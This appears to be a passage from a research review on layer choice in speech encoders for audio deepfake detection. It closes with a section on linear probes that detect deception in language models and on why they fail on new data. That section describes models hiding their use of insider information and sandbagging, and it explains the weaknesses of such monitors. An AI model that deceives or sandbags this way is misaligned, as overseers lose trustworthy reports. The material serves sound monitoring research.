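|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.68% | – |
| 4 | 21.01% | 23.22% |
| 6 | 20.98% | 20.70% |
| 8 | – | 18.98% |
| 10 | – | 18.37% |
| 12 | 21.74% (all layers) | 17.78% |
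| 24 | – | 17.97% (all layers) |

Four to six layers of a small encoder, or 10 to 12 of a large one, detect synthetic speech as well as the full network. For example, the small wav2vec 2.0 model with the simpler classifier had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.48% on ASVspoof 2019 with six layers and 0.68% with all 12. On a later ASVspoof test set with unfamiliar fakes and compressed audio, its EER was 14.02% with six layers and 15.58% with all 12.

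Results differed widely between test sets. On two sets of Chinese speech, every small system had an EER between 54% and 74%, which is worse than guessing. The large systems also failed, with EERs between 45% and 70%. These two sets raise the averages a great deal. Without them, the complete large encoders do slightly better than the 12-layer versions (mean EER of 8.3% compared with 8.5%), while six layers of a small encoder still do better than 12 (10.5% compared with 11.0%).

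On other datasets, the number of layers made little difference, or keeping more of them helped. On a collection of Latin American Spanish, all 60 combinations of encoder, classifier and number of layers had an EER between 9.8% and 10.2%, so something other than the choice of layers must limit performance. On recordings with altered background sound, the EER of the small WavLM with the simpler classifier fell from 12.27% with two layers to 2.44% with all 12.

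The shortened networks show that a detector can usually work without the upper half of an encoder. The first 12 of 24 layers include the middle of the network, so this doesn't show that the lowest layers are best. In large encoders, keeping only four layers made the results much worse.

In *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the time-averaged activations of each layer, using eight types of fake from ASVspoof 5. They tested the classifiers on new fakes from ASVspoof 5 and on three other collections, including In-the-Wild, which contains real and fake recordings of public figures from the internet. In all six encoders, the EER generally fell sharply from the first layers to the middle ones and rose again towards the output.

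Serrano and colleagues compared the best layer with a classifier that combines all layers using learned weights and attention:

| Encoder | Layers | Best layer | Mean EER, best layer | Mean EER, all layers | In-the-Wild, best layer | In-the-Wild, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATs | 12 | 6 | 24.1% | 25.4% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12 | 8 | 20.7% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| WavLM | 12 | 4 | 22.0% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 16.7% |
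| WavLM | 24 | 8 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| XLS-R | 24 | 6 | 10.6% | 9.4% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| MMS | 48 | 9 | 12.3% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 18.1% |

(BEATs was pretrained on general audio rather than speech alone, and MMS on speech in more than 1,000 languages. The means cover all four test collections.)

On average, the single layer did better on three encoders and the combination on the other three. Serrano and colleagues picked the best layer by looking at the test results, which an operator couldn't do in advance, so the single-layer figures are optimistic. The two classifiers also pool activations over time differently, so some of the large gap on the small WavLM may come from the pooling and not from the extra layers. Still, an operator who uses a single early or middle layer doesn't have to run the layers above it. Leaving those layers out cut the size of the system by up to 80%.

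These results agree with those of El Kheir and colleagues more than the labels "lower" and "intermediate" suggest. In the 24-layer encoders, the best layers were 6 and 8, both well within the first 12. The studies conflict mainly where researchers treat the learned weights as a ranking of the layers.

### A layer's weight and its usefulness

Serrano and colleagues also examined the weights in their all-layer classifier. For four encoders, the weights broadly agreed with the single-layer tests. For XLS-R and BEATs, high layers received large weights even though layer 6 was the best single layer in both. By contrast, El Kheir and colleagues found that low layers had the largest weights in their large wav2vec 2.0 model, which belongs to the same multilingual family as XLS-R. Large weights can therefore fall on high layers in one encoder and low layers in a closely related one when the training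 data and classifier differ.

One reason is that training fits the weights to familiar fakes. Let *z* = Σ *a_l* *h_l* be the weighted sum at one time step, where *a_l* is the softmax weight of layer *l* and *h_l* its activation. If *L* is the training loss, the score *s_l* behind each weight changes in proportion to

∂*L*/∂*s_l* = *a_l* (∂*L*/∂*z*) · (*h_l* − *z*).

Once the classifier separates the real and fake training examples almost perfectly, ∂*L*/∂*z* is close to zero and the weights barely change. This process does not favour layers that would work on new data. The problem arises in practice, since Serrano and colleagues report that their classifiers very quickly reached almost zero error on held-out speakers. Beheshti and colleagues make a similar objection to the weights of El Kheir and colleagues, who also ran most of their tests on familiar sources.

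Differences in scale between layers also distort the weights, since a layer whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* suggests that the weights both even out these differences and pick out informative layers. El Kheir and colleagues' simpler classifier normalises the activations only after adding the layers together, so the problem remains.

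The choice of classifier can also change the layer weights. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) trained two classifiers to recognise emotion from the same encoders. A linear classifier used only layers above the ninth, while a larger one also used much lower layers. They then swapped the layer weights between the two classifiers and trained them again. The linear classifier's accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points on each of four encoders, so two very different sets of weights worked about equally well for it. The larger classifier's mean accuracy was 68.6% with the linear classifier's weights and 73.3% with its own.

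A layer that does poorly alone can still be useful in combination with others. Using all layers of XLS-R instead of only layer 6 cut the EER on a multilingual test set from 11.9% to 6.6%, but raised it on In-the-Wild from 5.6% to 9.8%. The upper layers may help detect some fakes and make others harder to detect, although the difference in pooling could also have affected the results.

Xiao and Vu (2025), in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*, attached a separate classifier to each of the 24 layers and one more to the convolutional output, instead of mixing the layers' activations. Each classifier learns a centre for real speech and scores a recording by its cosine similarity to that centre. Training pulls real recordings together and pushes fakes away, on the assumption that real speech is more consistent than the output of many different generators. The detector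 adds up the 25 scores.

After training on ASVspoof 2019, this detector had an EER of 6.90% on In-the-Wild, compared with 10.97% for a similar classifier that used a weighted sum of activations. The weighted-sum classifier relied on only a few layers, which were different in each of five training runs. Evidently, many layers separate the kinds of fakes in the training data well enough, and which of them receive the weight is a matter of chance.

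Xiao and Vu also trained a version that learns a weight for each layer's score, and it consistently gave high weights to layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21. These weights are better evidence than weights on activations, because they were stable between runs and the scores are cosine similarities, which all lie between −1 and 1. But they were also learned from familiar fakes. Compared with simply adding the scores, using the weights lowered the EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 5.27% to 4.88% but raised it on In-the-Wild from 6.90% to 7.52%. The evidence for layers 4 to 8 is stronger because they include the layer that did best when Serrano and colleagues tested single layers on new data. Layers 18 to 21 have no such support.

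### Disagreement over a single encoder

Testing layers separately avoids the problems with weights, but it doesn't always give the same answer. Four studies have named a best layer for the 12-layer WavLM:

| Study | Training data | Test data | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | ASVspoof 5 | New fakes from ASVspoof 5 and three other collections | 4 |
| Elabid and Arar | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 5 |
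| Elabid and Arar | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | 4 |
| Mallat and colleagues, on attention heads | ASVspoof 5 | New fakes from ASVspoof 5 | 7 |
| Mallat and colleagues, on acoustic properties | ASVspoof 5 | New fakes from ASVspoof 5 | 11 |

The last two rows are both studies by Mallat and colleagues, who used linear probes on ASVspoof 5. The probes in the layer 11 study used both the mean and the standard deviation of the activations over time, while those in the layer 7 study used only the mean. This may have affected which layer did best, although Elabid and Arar found little difference between the two kinds of pooling with a small nonlinear classifier. Layer 4 did best when researchers tested on data from outside the training collection. Mallat and colleagues didn't do this in either study, so the advantage of deeper layers could be specific to ASVspoof 5.

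Shortcuts can also change the ranking. In ASVspoof 2019, real recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fakes. Elabid and Arar trained and tested classifiers on each of the 12 layers, first with these silences and then without them. Layer 5 stayed the best on the ASVspoof 2019 test set, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to twelfth as its EER rose from 3.15% to 15.97%, and layer 2 fell from fifth to tenth. With a stricter definition of silence, which may also have removed some quiet speech, layer 6 overtook layer 5. El Kheir and colleagues trained several of their systems on the same collection and don't mention trimming, so silence may explain some of the weight on the lowest layers, though it can't easily explain the similar pattern for songs.

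The other study by Mallat and colleagues, *A Head-Level Investigative Study of Self-Supervised Backbones for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026), examined the attention heads within each layer. Each layer of the small encoders has 12 heads, which determine how much each vector draws on other parts of the recording. At layer 7 of WavLM, removing the three least helpful heads cut the EER from 5.66% to 4.92% without retraining the probe. A layer can therefore contain both heads that help a detector and heads that harm it.

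The heads also focused on fewer moments in fake speech than in real speech. This difference was largest at layer 7 of WavLM and layer 5 of wav2vec 2.0, where the study's probes also did best. Mallat and colleagues suggest using this difference to choose a layer without training a probe. But Serrano and colleagues found layers 4 and 8 best for these two encoders, so the method may not find the best layer for other collections.

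### The last layers

Despite these disagreements, the last layer is usually a poor choice. El Kheir and colleagues could generally discard the upper half of an encoder with little loss in performance, and Serrano and colleagues found that error rose towards the output. In Xiao and Vu's detector, layers 22 to 24 had very high error rates on In-the-Wild. Even in the study that favoured layer 11 of WavLM, the EER rose from 6.07% at layer 11 to 7.3% at layer 12. Pasad and colleagues found the same weakness in speech recognition and language understanding, so it extends beyond deepfake detection.

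Adding a language model on top of an encoder doesn't make synthetic speech easier to detect either. *Spooftral* (2026) tested Voxtral, which passes an audio encoder's output through an adapter into a language model. Linear probes separated real from fake speech less well after the language-model layers than after the adapter. The paper attributes this to the language-model layers emphasizing meaning and weakening the traces of synthesis.

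Upper layers help most with partly faked speech, at least when combined with the rest of the network. El Kheir and colleagues tested six pairings of a large encoder and a classifier on an English set of such recordings, and the complete network had the lowest EER in every pairing. The complete network beat the best shortened version by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

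## Whether speech probes hold up on new data

Speech deepfake detectors can be nearly perfect on recordings like those in their training data and almost useless on others. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve published designs and trained them on ASVspoof 2019. RawGAT-ST did best on that collection's own evaluation set, with an EER of 1.2%, but its EER was 37.2% on In-the-Wild, which the researchers created to test detectors under realistic conditions. None of the designs got below 33.9% on In-the-Wild, and many did worse than guessing.

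In-the-Wild contains 20.7 hours of real speech by 58 politicians and celebrities and 17.2 hours of fake speech in their voices. The labels are reliable because the fakes come from 219 video and audio files whose makers openly presented them as fakes, such as one of Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*. For each speaker, the researchers looked for real recordings that were similar to the fakes in background noise, emotion and length.

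Adding the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set to the training data of another design, RawNet2, lowered its EER on In-the-Wild only from 33.9% to 33.1% in tests by Müller and colleagues. The added data was of the same kind as the original training data. All of ASVspoof 2019 comes from VCTK, a collection of studio recordings. According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the organisers' description of the data, recording conditions are identical throughout, and the development set contains fakes from the same generators as the training set. Developers use the development set to choose between versions of a detector, but a low error there is no evidence that the detector will work on fakes from other generators or speech recorded with other microphones.

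These detectors were trained only on ASVspoof recordings, without a pretrained encoder. Classifiers on frozen encoders often transfer better, but they can rely on the same shortcuts.

### Silence and compression

The best-documented shortcut is the longer silence at the start and end of real recordings in ASVspoof 2019. Xiao and Vu trained their detector, which has a classifier on every layer of XLS-R, with and without these silences. Training without them raised its EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 0.33% to 5.27%, but lowered its EER on new data, from In-the-Wild, from 16.83% to 6.90%.

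Choosing a deep layer doesn't avoid this shortcut, since the silences affected the classifiers on all layers. The effect was strongest near the input, where classifiers on layers 1 to 3 mistook many real In-the-Wild recordings for fakes, probably because the silent parts of those recordings contain different noise. But trimming the silences also made the detector accept more of the fakes, and it helps some designs less than others. For two earlier detectors that Xiao and Vu list for comparison, trimming cut the EER on In-the-Wild only from about 11.1% to 9.5% for one and 10.3% for the other.

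Compression can mislead a detector in a similar way. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) fine-tuned XLS-R on ASVspoof 2019, training the encoder's weights as well as a classifier. Five versions with different additions to the training data had EERs of 0.17–0.61% on the development set of ASVspoof 5 but 10.65–19.26% on its evaluation set. The version with the highest error recognised nearly all the fakes of every type but failed on real recordings that had gone through lossy compression. The organisers had compressed both real and fake recordings, so a detector that treats compression as a sign of synthesis will catch the fakes but wrongly flag the real speech.

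Adding compressed recordings to the training data had little effect. A version trained only on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 7.68% on the evaluation set. Adding recordings compressed with the most troublesome codec cut this only to 7.58%, while adding noise, reverberation and simulated channel distortion cut it to 3.57%. Training on more varied sources didn't always help. Another version trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 4.98%, which rose to 10.17% when Lopez and colleagues added ASVspoof 2019 and their own fakes from 28 vocoders to its training data.

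Neural codecs, which compress speech with one network and rebuild it with another, are a harder problem because some speech generators also use them. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors that had EERs of 8–9% on ASVspoof 5 but 31–45% on speech produced with neural codecs. Training them on such speech instead lowered the latter EERs to 10–22% but raised those on ASVspoof 5 to 52% and 68%. The detectors had learned traces of particular codecs, so a detector that was good at catching these fakes could also flag real callers if a phone or internet service used the same codecs to transmit their speech.

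### Choosing layers that transfer

Beheshti and colleagues looked for layers that keep working when the source of the recordings changes. They trained a separate classifier on each of the 24 layers of a frozen encoder, using ASVspoof 2019. The input was the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of each activation entry over time, or 4,096 numbers per recording. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees (200 in this case). They then tested each classifier on six collections and scored layer *l* by its average balanced accuracy,

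Score(*l*) = (1/(*S*·*M*)) Σ_*s* Σ_*m* BalAcc(*l*, *s*, *m*),

where *s* runs over *S* = 5 random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, and *m* runs over the *M* = 6 collections. Five of these were new domains: In-the-Wild, ASVspoof 5, the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, FakeAVCeleb and WaveFake. The sixth was the evaluation set of ASVspoof 2019.

The researchers took the four best layers of each encoder and trained a small neural network on them, again using only ASVspoof 2019. The network pools each layer over time with learned weights, joins the results and classifies the recording. They trimmed silences from the training recordings and added reverberation and noise to some of them. The table shows results from one training run per encoder. XLSR-53 is a predecessor of XLS-R, pretrained on 53 languages.

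| Encoder | Chosen layers | Mean EER, five new collections | EER, In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 6, 7, 17, 19 | 4.59% | 4.58% |
| WavLM, 24 layers | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7.14% | 9.68% |
| XLSR-53 | 14, 17, 20, 21 | 8.91% | 13.01% |

Over three runs, the XLS-R detector had a mean equal error rate (EER) of 4.81% on the new collections, ranging from 1.08% on FakeAVCeleb to 11.03% on ASVspoof 5. It has only 1.34 million trainable parameters.

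The best layers depend on the encoder. Layers 19 and 17 ranked first and third on XLS-R but 19th and 16th on WavLM. The exact choice of layers matters less than the general region. Beheshti and colleagues tried seven variants for XLS-R that swapped or added layers in the middle and later parts of the network, and the mean EER stayed between 4.69% and 5.15%, a range about as narrow as that of repeated runs of the same detector. Layers 6 and 19 alone gave 4.53%. There was also no natural cutoff after four layers. The fifth-best layer, where the researchers saw a plateau begin, scored 76.2%, almost the same as the fourth-best at 76.4%.

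On In-the-Wild, the detector's error was 28% lower than that of Xiao and Vu's detector, which used the same encoder and training collection but all 24 of the encoder's layers. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from choosing layers, because Beheshti and colleagues didn't report a version of their network that used all 24, and their network also pools and combines the activations differently from Xiao and Vu's. Replacing its learned pooling with a simple mean raised the mean EER from 4.59% to 5.53%.

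### Warning signs in familiar data

Beheshti and colleagues also trained the network on four sets of layers that violated their ranking, to find out how much a bad choice of layers would hurt performance.

| Layers of XLS-R | ASVspoof 2019, development set | ASVspoof 2019, evaluation set | Mean of five new collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 17, 19 (chosen) | 0.12% | 3.29% | 4.59% |
| 21, 22, 23, 24 | 0.30% | 3.20% | 8.74% |
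| 1, 2, 21, 22 | 0.20% | 3.80% | 10.03% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.21% | 8.80% | 12.55% |
| 1, 2, 23, 24 | 0.39% | 11.04% | 25.28% |

All five detectors do very well on the development set, but the worst is wrong about a quarter of the time on new data. According to the paper's own figures, layers 1, 2, 23 and 24 had the highest development-set error of any combination tested, although the paper describes them as combining the lowest error there with the highest error on new data. The chosen layers did better than all four bad sets on the development set as well as on new data.

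Error on the development set was a fairly good guide to error on new data. All 14 versions of the detector with an EER of 0.13% or less on the development set had a mean EER of at most 6.5% on the new collections, so a developer who chose the layer with the lowest development error would have avoided the worst layers.

But the developer would have had no reason to expect a serious problem with the others. The development set has 2,548 real recordings, so an EER of 0.12% means that three of them are misclassified, and 0.20% means five. The developer couldn't have told from two extra errors that the error on new data would double. Development EER was also only loosely related to EER on new data. The version with simple mean pooling and the one that used layers 1, 2, 21 and 22 both had a development EER of 0.20%, but their mean EERs on new data were 5.53% and 10.03%.

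The ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, which includes fakes from new generators, is a better test. It would have exposed two of the bad layer sets. But layers 21 to 24 did slightly better on it than the chosen layers, even though their error was nearly twice as high on the new collections. New fakes are therefore not enough for a realistic test if the real speech still comes from the same studio.

### Labels from the test collections

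A more serious problem is that Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers using labelled recordings from the same collections on which they reported their results. An operator facing unknown fakes wouldn't have those labels. As a check, the researchers repeated the ranking six times, leaving out a different collection each time. Layers 6 and 19 ranked in the top four every time, layer 17 four times, and layer 7 only twice.

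This shows that no single collection determined the ranking. But the researchers didn't leave out each collection in turn, choose layers using the rest, and report the finished detector's error on the one left out. Using the labels probably gave only a small advantage, because swapping nearby layers barely changed the error. Even so, the check relied on labels from the other five collections, so it supports a method for developers who already have varied test data rather than only a training set.

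The researchers also point to their detector's EER of 0.86% on the ASVspoof 5 development set, which they didn't use in the ranking. This is weak evidence, since the detectors by Lopez and colleagues had even lower error rates on that set but still failed on the evaluation set.

Averaging over collections also hides differences between them. The first six layers of XLS-R had an EER of 4.16% on In-the-Wild, lower than that of the chosen layers. On ASVspoof 5 their EER was higher, at 14.04% compared with 10.75%. Which layers transfer best therefore depends partly on where the new recordings come from.

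### Linear probes and shifted scores

Beheshti and colleagues used decision trees because, in their preliminary experiments, linear probes had near-chance accuracy on new collections. This would be important, since many proposed deception monitors are linear, but the paper gives no figures. Other evidence suggests that linear probes don't always fail. Xiao and Vu cite earlier results for logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on three sizes of frozen XLS-R. The probe's EER on In-the-Wild was 21.3% with 300 million parameters, 18.7% with one billion and 7.2% with two billion, even with the silences left in.

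The two findings may be compatible, because a shift in all scores on new recordings can greatly reduce accuracy at the old threshold without changing the EER. Lopez and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. Their best overall detector had an EER of 3.19% on In-the-Wild, but with a fixed threshold of 0.5 it misclassified 9.7% of the recordings, about three times as many as the EER would suggest.

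Shifted scores may also have influenced the layer ranking, which uses balanced accuracy. When Beheshti and colleagues ranked the layers of XLS-R by EER instead, the top four were layers 7 to 10. Their mean EER was 5.13%, close to that of the originally chosen layers, but their EER on In-the-Wild was 6.68%, compared with 4.58% for the original layers.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Some researchers hope that freezing an encoder will keep it from learning the peculiarities of a small training set. *Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training frozen and fine-tuned detectors in the same way on ASVspoof 2019. One of the frozen encoders was XEUS, a 577-million-parameter model pretrained on more than a million hours of audio in 4,057 languages. The others, XLSR-53 and the 24-layer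 WavLM, each have a little over half as many parameters. Each detector also received hand-designed features of the sound spectrum.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the EER over three training runs. The frozen detectors here use a small attention-based classifier, and the fine-tuned one uses AASIST.

| Encoder | Trainable numbers | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
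|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEUS, frozen | 0.39 million | 2.1 ± 0.2% | 8.0 ± 0.6% | 34.0 ± 3.0% | 16.7 ± 0.8% |
| WavLM, frozen | 0.39 million | 4.5 ± 0.5% | 9.7 ± 0.8% | 31.8 ± 1.0% | 32.1 ± 1.1% |
| XLSR-53, frozen | 0.39 million | 21.8 ± 16.7% | 35.0 ± 4.6% | 40.5 ± 7.8% | 39.6 ± 8.0% |
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | 316 million | 2.5 ± 1.7% | 6.3 ± 3.6% | 24.4 ± 6.4% | 27.8 ± 2.2% |

Frozen XEUS did much better than the fine-tuned detector on ASVspoof 5, slightly worse on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfakes and much worse on In-the-Wild. But this compares two different encoders. With XLSR-53 in both cases, fine-tuning lowered the mean error on every collection, whichever classifier was used with the frozen encoder. The results show that a frozen encoder can sometimes match a fine-tuned one if it starts out with more suitable activations. They don't show that freezing improves transfer, because Hurt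 and colleagues didn't fine-tune XEUS.

The frozen detectors were more consistent than the fine-tuned ones, at least with XEUS and WavLM. The three fine-tuned detectors differed only in their random seeds, yet their EERs on In-the-Wild ranged from 18.9% to 31.4%. Frozen XLSR-53 was unstable even on familiar data, with EERs of 10.4%, 14.0% and 41.0%, so training a single detector could have given a misleading picture of this encoder.

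Results on familiar data were also no useful guide to when to stop training. In one fine-tuning run, the development error fell from 0.30% after five passes through the training data to 0.12% after ten, and stayed there after fifteen. Error on the new collections didn't follow the same pattern. The finished detector had the same development error as the XLS-R detector by Beheshti and colleagues but did far worse on In-the-Wild.

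The classifier matters as well, and the best one depends on the encoder. With XEUS, the attention-based classifier had a lower mean error than AASIST on every collection. On ASVspoof 5, for example, its EER was 16.7%, compared with 23.0% for AASIST. With XLSR-53, AASIST did as well or better on every collection.

XEUS may also have had an unfair advantage. Its pretraining audio included VCTK, the source of ASVspoof 2019 and much of ASVspoof 2021, and Multilingual LibriSpeech, the source of ASVspoof 5. This overlap can't fully explain its lead, because XLSR-53 was also pretrained on Multilingual LibriSpeech and still had an EER of 39.6% on ASVspoof 5. Size alone doesn't explain XLSR-53's poor results, since WavLM is about as large and did better on all the collections. XEUS did worst on In-the-Wild, but these comparisons can't show whether its other results depend on pretraining on similar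 recordings.

Other studies confirm that fine-tuned detectors can transfer well. Beheshti and colleagues cite a fine-tuned version of XLS-R with an EER of 4.78% on In-the-Wild, close to the 4.94% of their own detector. On the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set, the fine-tuned version had an EER of 0.10% and theirs had 3.22%. But success on one new collection doesn't guarantee success on another. One of the fine-tuned detectors by Lopez and colleagues had an EER of 2.12% on In-the-Wild and 19.26% on ASVspoof 5.

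### From 5% to 40% on the same recordings

Frozen encoders have produced EERs on In-the-Wild from about 5% to 40%, even when researchers trained the classifiers on the same collection. Differences between encoders explain only part of this range. XLSR-53 had an EER of 13.0% in Beheshti and colleagues' study and 40.5% in Hurt and colleagues' study. WavLM had EERs of 9.7% and 31.8%, respectively.

One likely reason is the choice of layers. Hurt and colleagues used the last layer of XEUS and the average of the last four layers of XLSR-53, although earlier studies had found that the last layers are usually poor at detecting fakes. On XLS-R, switching from the chosen layers to the last four raised the error on In-the-Wild from 4.6% to 13.0%. In a separate experiment, Hurt and colleagues found that averaging the last four layers of XLSR-53 instead of using only the last one lowered its EER from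 52.4% to 44.5%. XEUS still did better than XLSR-53 with either method. But Hurt and colleagues tried no middle layers, so their ranking may reflect the encoders' last layers more than the encoders as a whole. With layers chosen for each encoder, the results for WavLM and XLSR-53 were much closer.

The treatment of the training recordings is another likely reason. Beheshti and colleagues trimmed silences and added reverberation and noise, while Hurt and colleagues added nothing and don't mention trimming. Silence alone more than doubled the error of Xiao and Vu's detector on In-the-Wild. Added noise may matter less. Lopez and colleagues found that simulated channel distortion cut the EER from 5.78% to 4.29%, but plain white noise raised it to 6.57%. Those detectors were fine-tuned, so a frozen encoder might benefit more or less. Nobody has changed these choices one at a time in the two pipelines,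 so how much each contributes is unknown.

### What makes ASVspoof 5 difficult

ASVspoof 5 is the hardest of the five new collections for the XLS-R detector. The detector's EER was 0.86% on the development set and 11.03% on the evaluation set. Beheshti and colleagues attribute the whole gap to fakes in the evaluation set that the organisers had altered to fool detectors, on the grounds that the two sets otherwise contain the same types of fake.

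The organisers' description contradicts this. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) lists eight types of fake in the development set and 16 different ones in the evaluation set. Only seven of the 16 are deliberately altered. The evaluation set also has different speakers, and its recordings have no silence at the start or end. Some are compressed, in 11 different ways. Any of these differences could raise the error.

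Results for individual types of fake can be used to estimate how much the alterations contribute. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*, Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on ASVspoof 5 using a frozen encoder, W2V-BERT 2.0. They added trainable vectors called prompts to the input of every layer, which changes the activations. The detector's EER was 0.24% on the development set and 3.60% on the evaluation set.

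Deliberate alteration made fakes harder to detect. It raised the EER from 0.76% to 3.48% for one generator, and from 0.88–1.61% to 4.16–4.97% for three others. But the hardest type, with an EER of 7.74%, was unaltered fakes from a publicly available version of the generator YourTTS. The development set also contains fakes from a version of YourTTS, so fakes from a new version of a familiar design can still be hard to detect.

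The EER averages about 3.9% across the seven altered types of fake and 2.1% across the nine unaltered types. Even the unaltered average is almost nine times the EER on the development set. These averages aren't directly comparable with an EER computed over all recordings together, but they suggest that the alterations account for only part of the gap.

Compression made less difference in this test. The EER was between 2.88% and 3.49% for six types of compression and 4.48% for the seventh, but Farhadipour and colleagues had included all seven in training. Compressed real speech may be the larger problem for a detector trained on the clean recordings of ASVspoof 2019, as it was for Lopez and colleagues.

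The collection is no longer difficult for the best systems. When it came out, two established designs without pretrained encoders had EERs of 29% and 36% on the evaluation set, even after training on ASVspoof 5 itself. The best entry in the organisers' competition combined several detectors and reached 2.59%. By November 2026, four commercial detectors had EERs between 0.38% and 0.79%, according to leaderboard results quoted in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that makes a competing detector. That detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes in 15 of the 16 types, including those altered to fool it. The unaltered YourTTS fakes accounted for 146 of its 302 remaining errors.

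## Why language-model probes fail on new data

A deception probe can fail on new data for three reasons. The layer it reads may lack the information that separates deceptive from honest replies in the new data. The layer may contain that information, but the probe may read a different direction that works only on its training data. Or the training labels may define the wrong target, so that even a probe that predicts them perfectly would miss the deception that matters.

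The remedy depends on the problem and may be a different layer, different weights or different data. To narrow down the cause, researchers can train a new probe at the same layer on labelled examples from the new data. If that probe also fails, the layer probably lacks the information in a form that such a probe can extract. If it succeeds, the original probe or its training data caused the failure.

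### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two entries, *s* and *d*, where *s* reflects an instruction to play a character and *d* reflects deception. In the training data, *s* averages 3 for deceptive replies and −3 for honest ones, while *d* averages 1 and −1. Both entries contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe weights each entry in proportion to the gap between its two averages, which gives the score 3*s* + *d*. Its AUROC on the training data is above 0.9999, compared with 0.92 for *d* alone, so that data provides no reason to ignore *s*.

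Now suppose that the new data contains no instructions to play a character, so *s* averages 0 for both kinds of reply. When the scores of two groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by Δ,

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score 3*s* + *d* has Δ = 2 and σ = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so its AUROC is 0.67. For *d* alone, σ is 1 and the AUROC is still 0.92. The shortcut now adds only noise, and its large weight lets that noise swamp the useful signal. If *s* instead averages −1 for deceptive replies and 1 for honest ones, the AUROC falls to 0.19, which is worse than guessing.

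Small changes to the example produce the other two kinds of failure. The table gives the AUROC on the new data.

| Reason for failure | Trained on old data | Trained on old data, *d* only | Trained on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction (as above) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Wrong target (in the old data, *d* is the same for both labels) | 0.50 | 0.92 or 0.08, by chance | 0.92 |
| Missing information (in the new data, *d* is the same for both labels) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

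In the wrong-target case, the old data contains no information about whether a high *d* means deception or honesty, so random noise determines which one a high *d* indicates in a probe restricted to *d*.

### The right layer but the wrong direction

Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran similar comparisons on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They averaged the activations at layer 15 of 32 over each reply. They chose that layer because probes had transferred best there in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026).

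The training data came from role-playing scenarios in which the model has a chance to lie. Yoo and Skapars removed ambiguous replies, leaving 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies. They tested the probe on three other datasets. In the first, a model acting as a trader reports on its trades and may hide its use of insider information. In the second, a model that has already hidden this is asked to confirm that it used no insider information. The third tests sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

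| Test data | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The right-hand column shows that layer 15 contains enough information to detect all three kinds of deception, but the probe trained on role-play uses it poorly.

To test whether role-play data could produce a better probe, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into principal components. The first component is the direction *v*₁ along which the training activations vary most, the next is the perpendicular direction *v*₂ with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept 100 components, so each activation *h* became 100 numbers *v_j*·*h* instead of 4,096. The probes in the right-hand column also used only these 100 numbers.

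Yoo and Skapars then searched for a subset of components that transfers. Starting with no components, they tried adding each remaining one in turn, training a probe on the role-play data with the enlarged set and measuring its AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain. They kept the component that raised the AUROC most, then repeated the step until no addition raised it by more than 0.001. To avoid testing on the examples used in the search, they searched on four fifths of the test domain and measured the result on the remaining fifth, then did the same for the other fifths.

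On average, the search chose 15 components for the report data, 8 for the confirmation data and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose to 0.929 on the report data and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the results of probes trained on those domains. Yoo and Skapars call this an upper bound. The role-play data determined the weights, but labels from the test domain determined which components the probe could use, and an operator facing an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have those labels. (It isn't a strict upper bound, because adding one component at a time can miss a better combination.)

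As in the worked example, the useful components were rarely the ones along which activations vary most. Ten of the 15 components on which the role-play probe relied most heavily were among the 12 with the highest variance, compared with only three of the 35 choices listed for the three searches. A probe limited to the same number of high-variance components matched the search only on the confirmation data, where transfer was already good.

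Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on the test domain, selected the components it weighted most heavily, and then trained a probe on role-play as before, using only those components. This worked well on the report data but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. Training on role-play must have given some of these components unsuitable weights, probably including some with the wrong sign.

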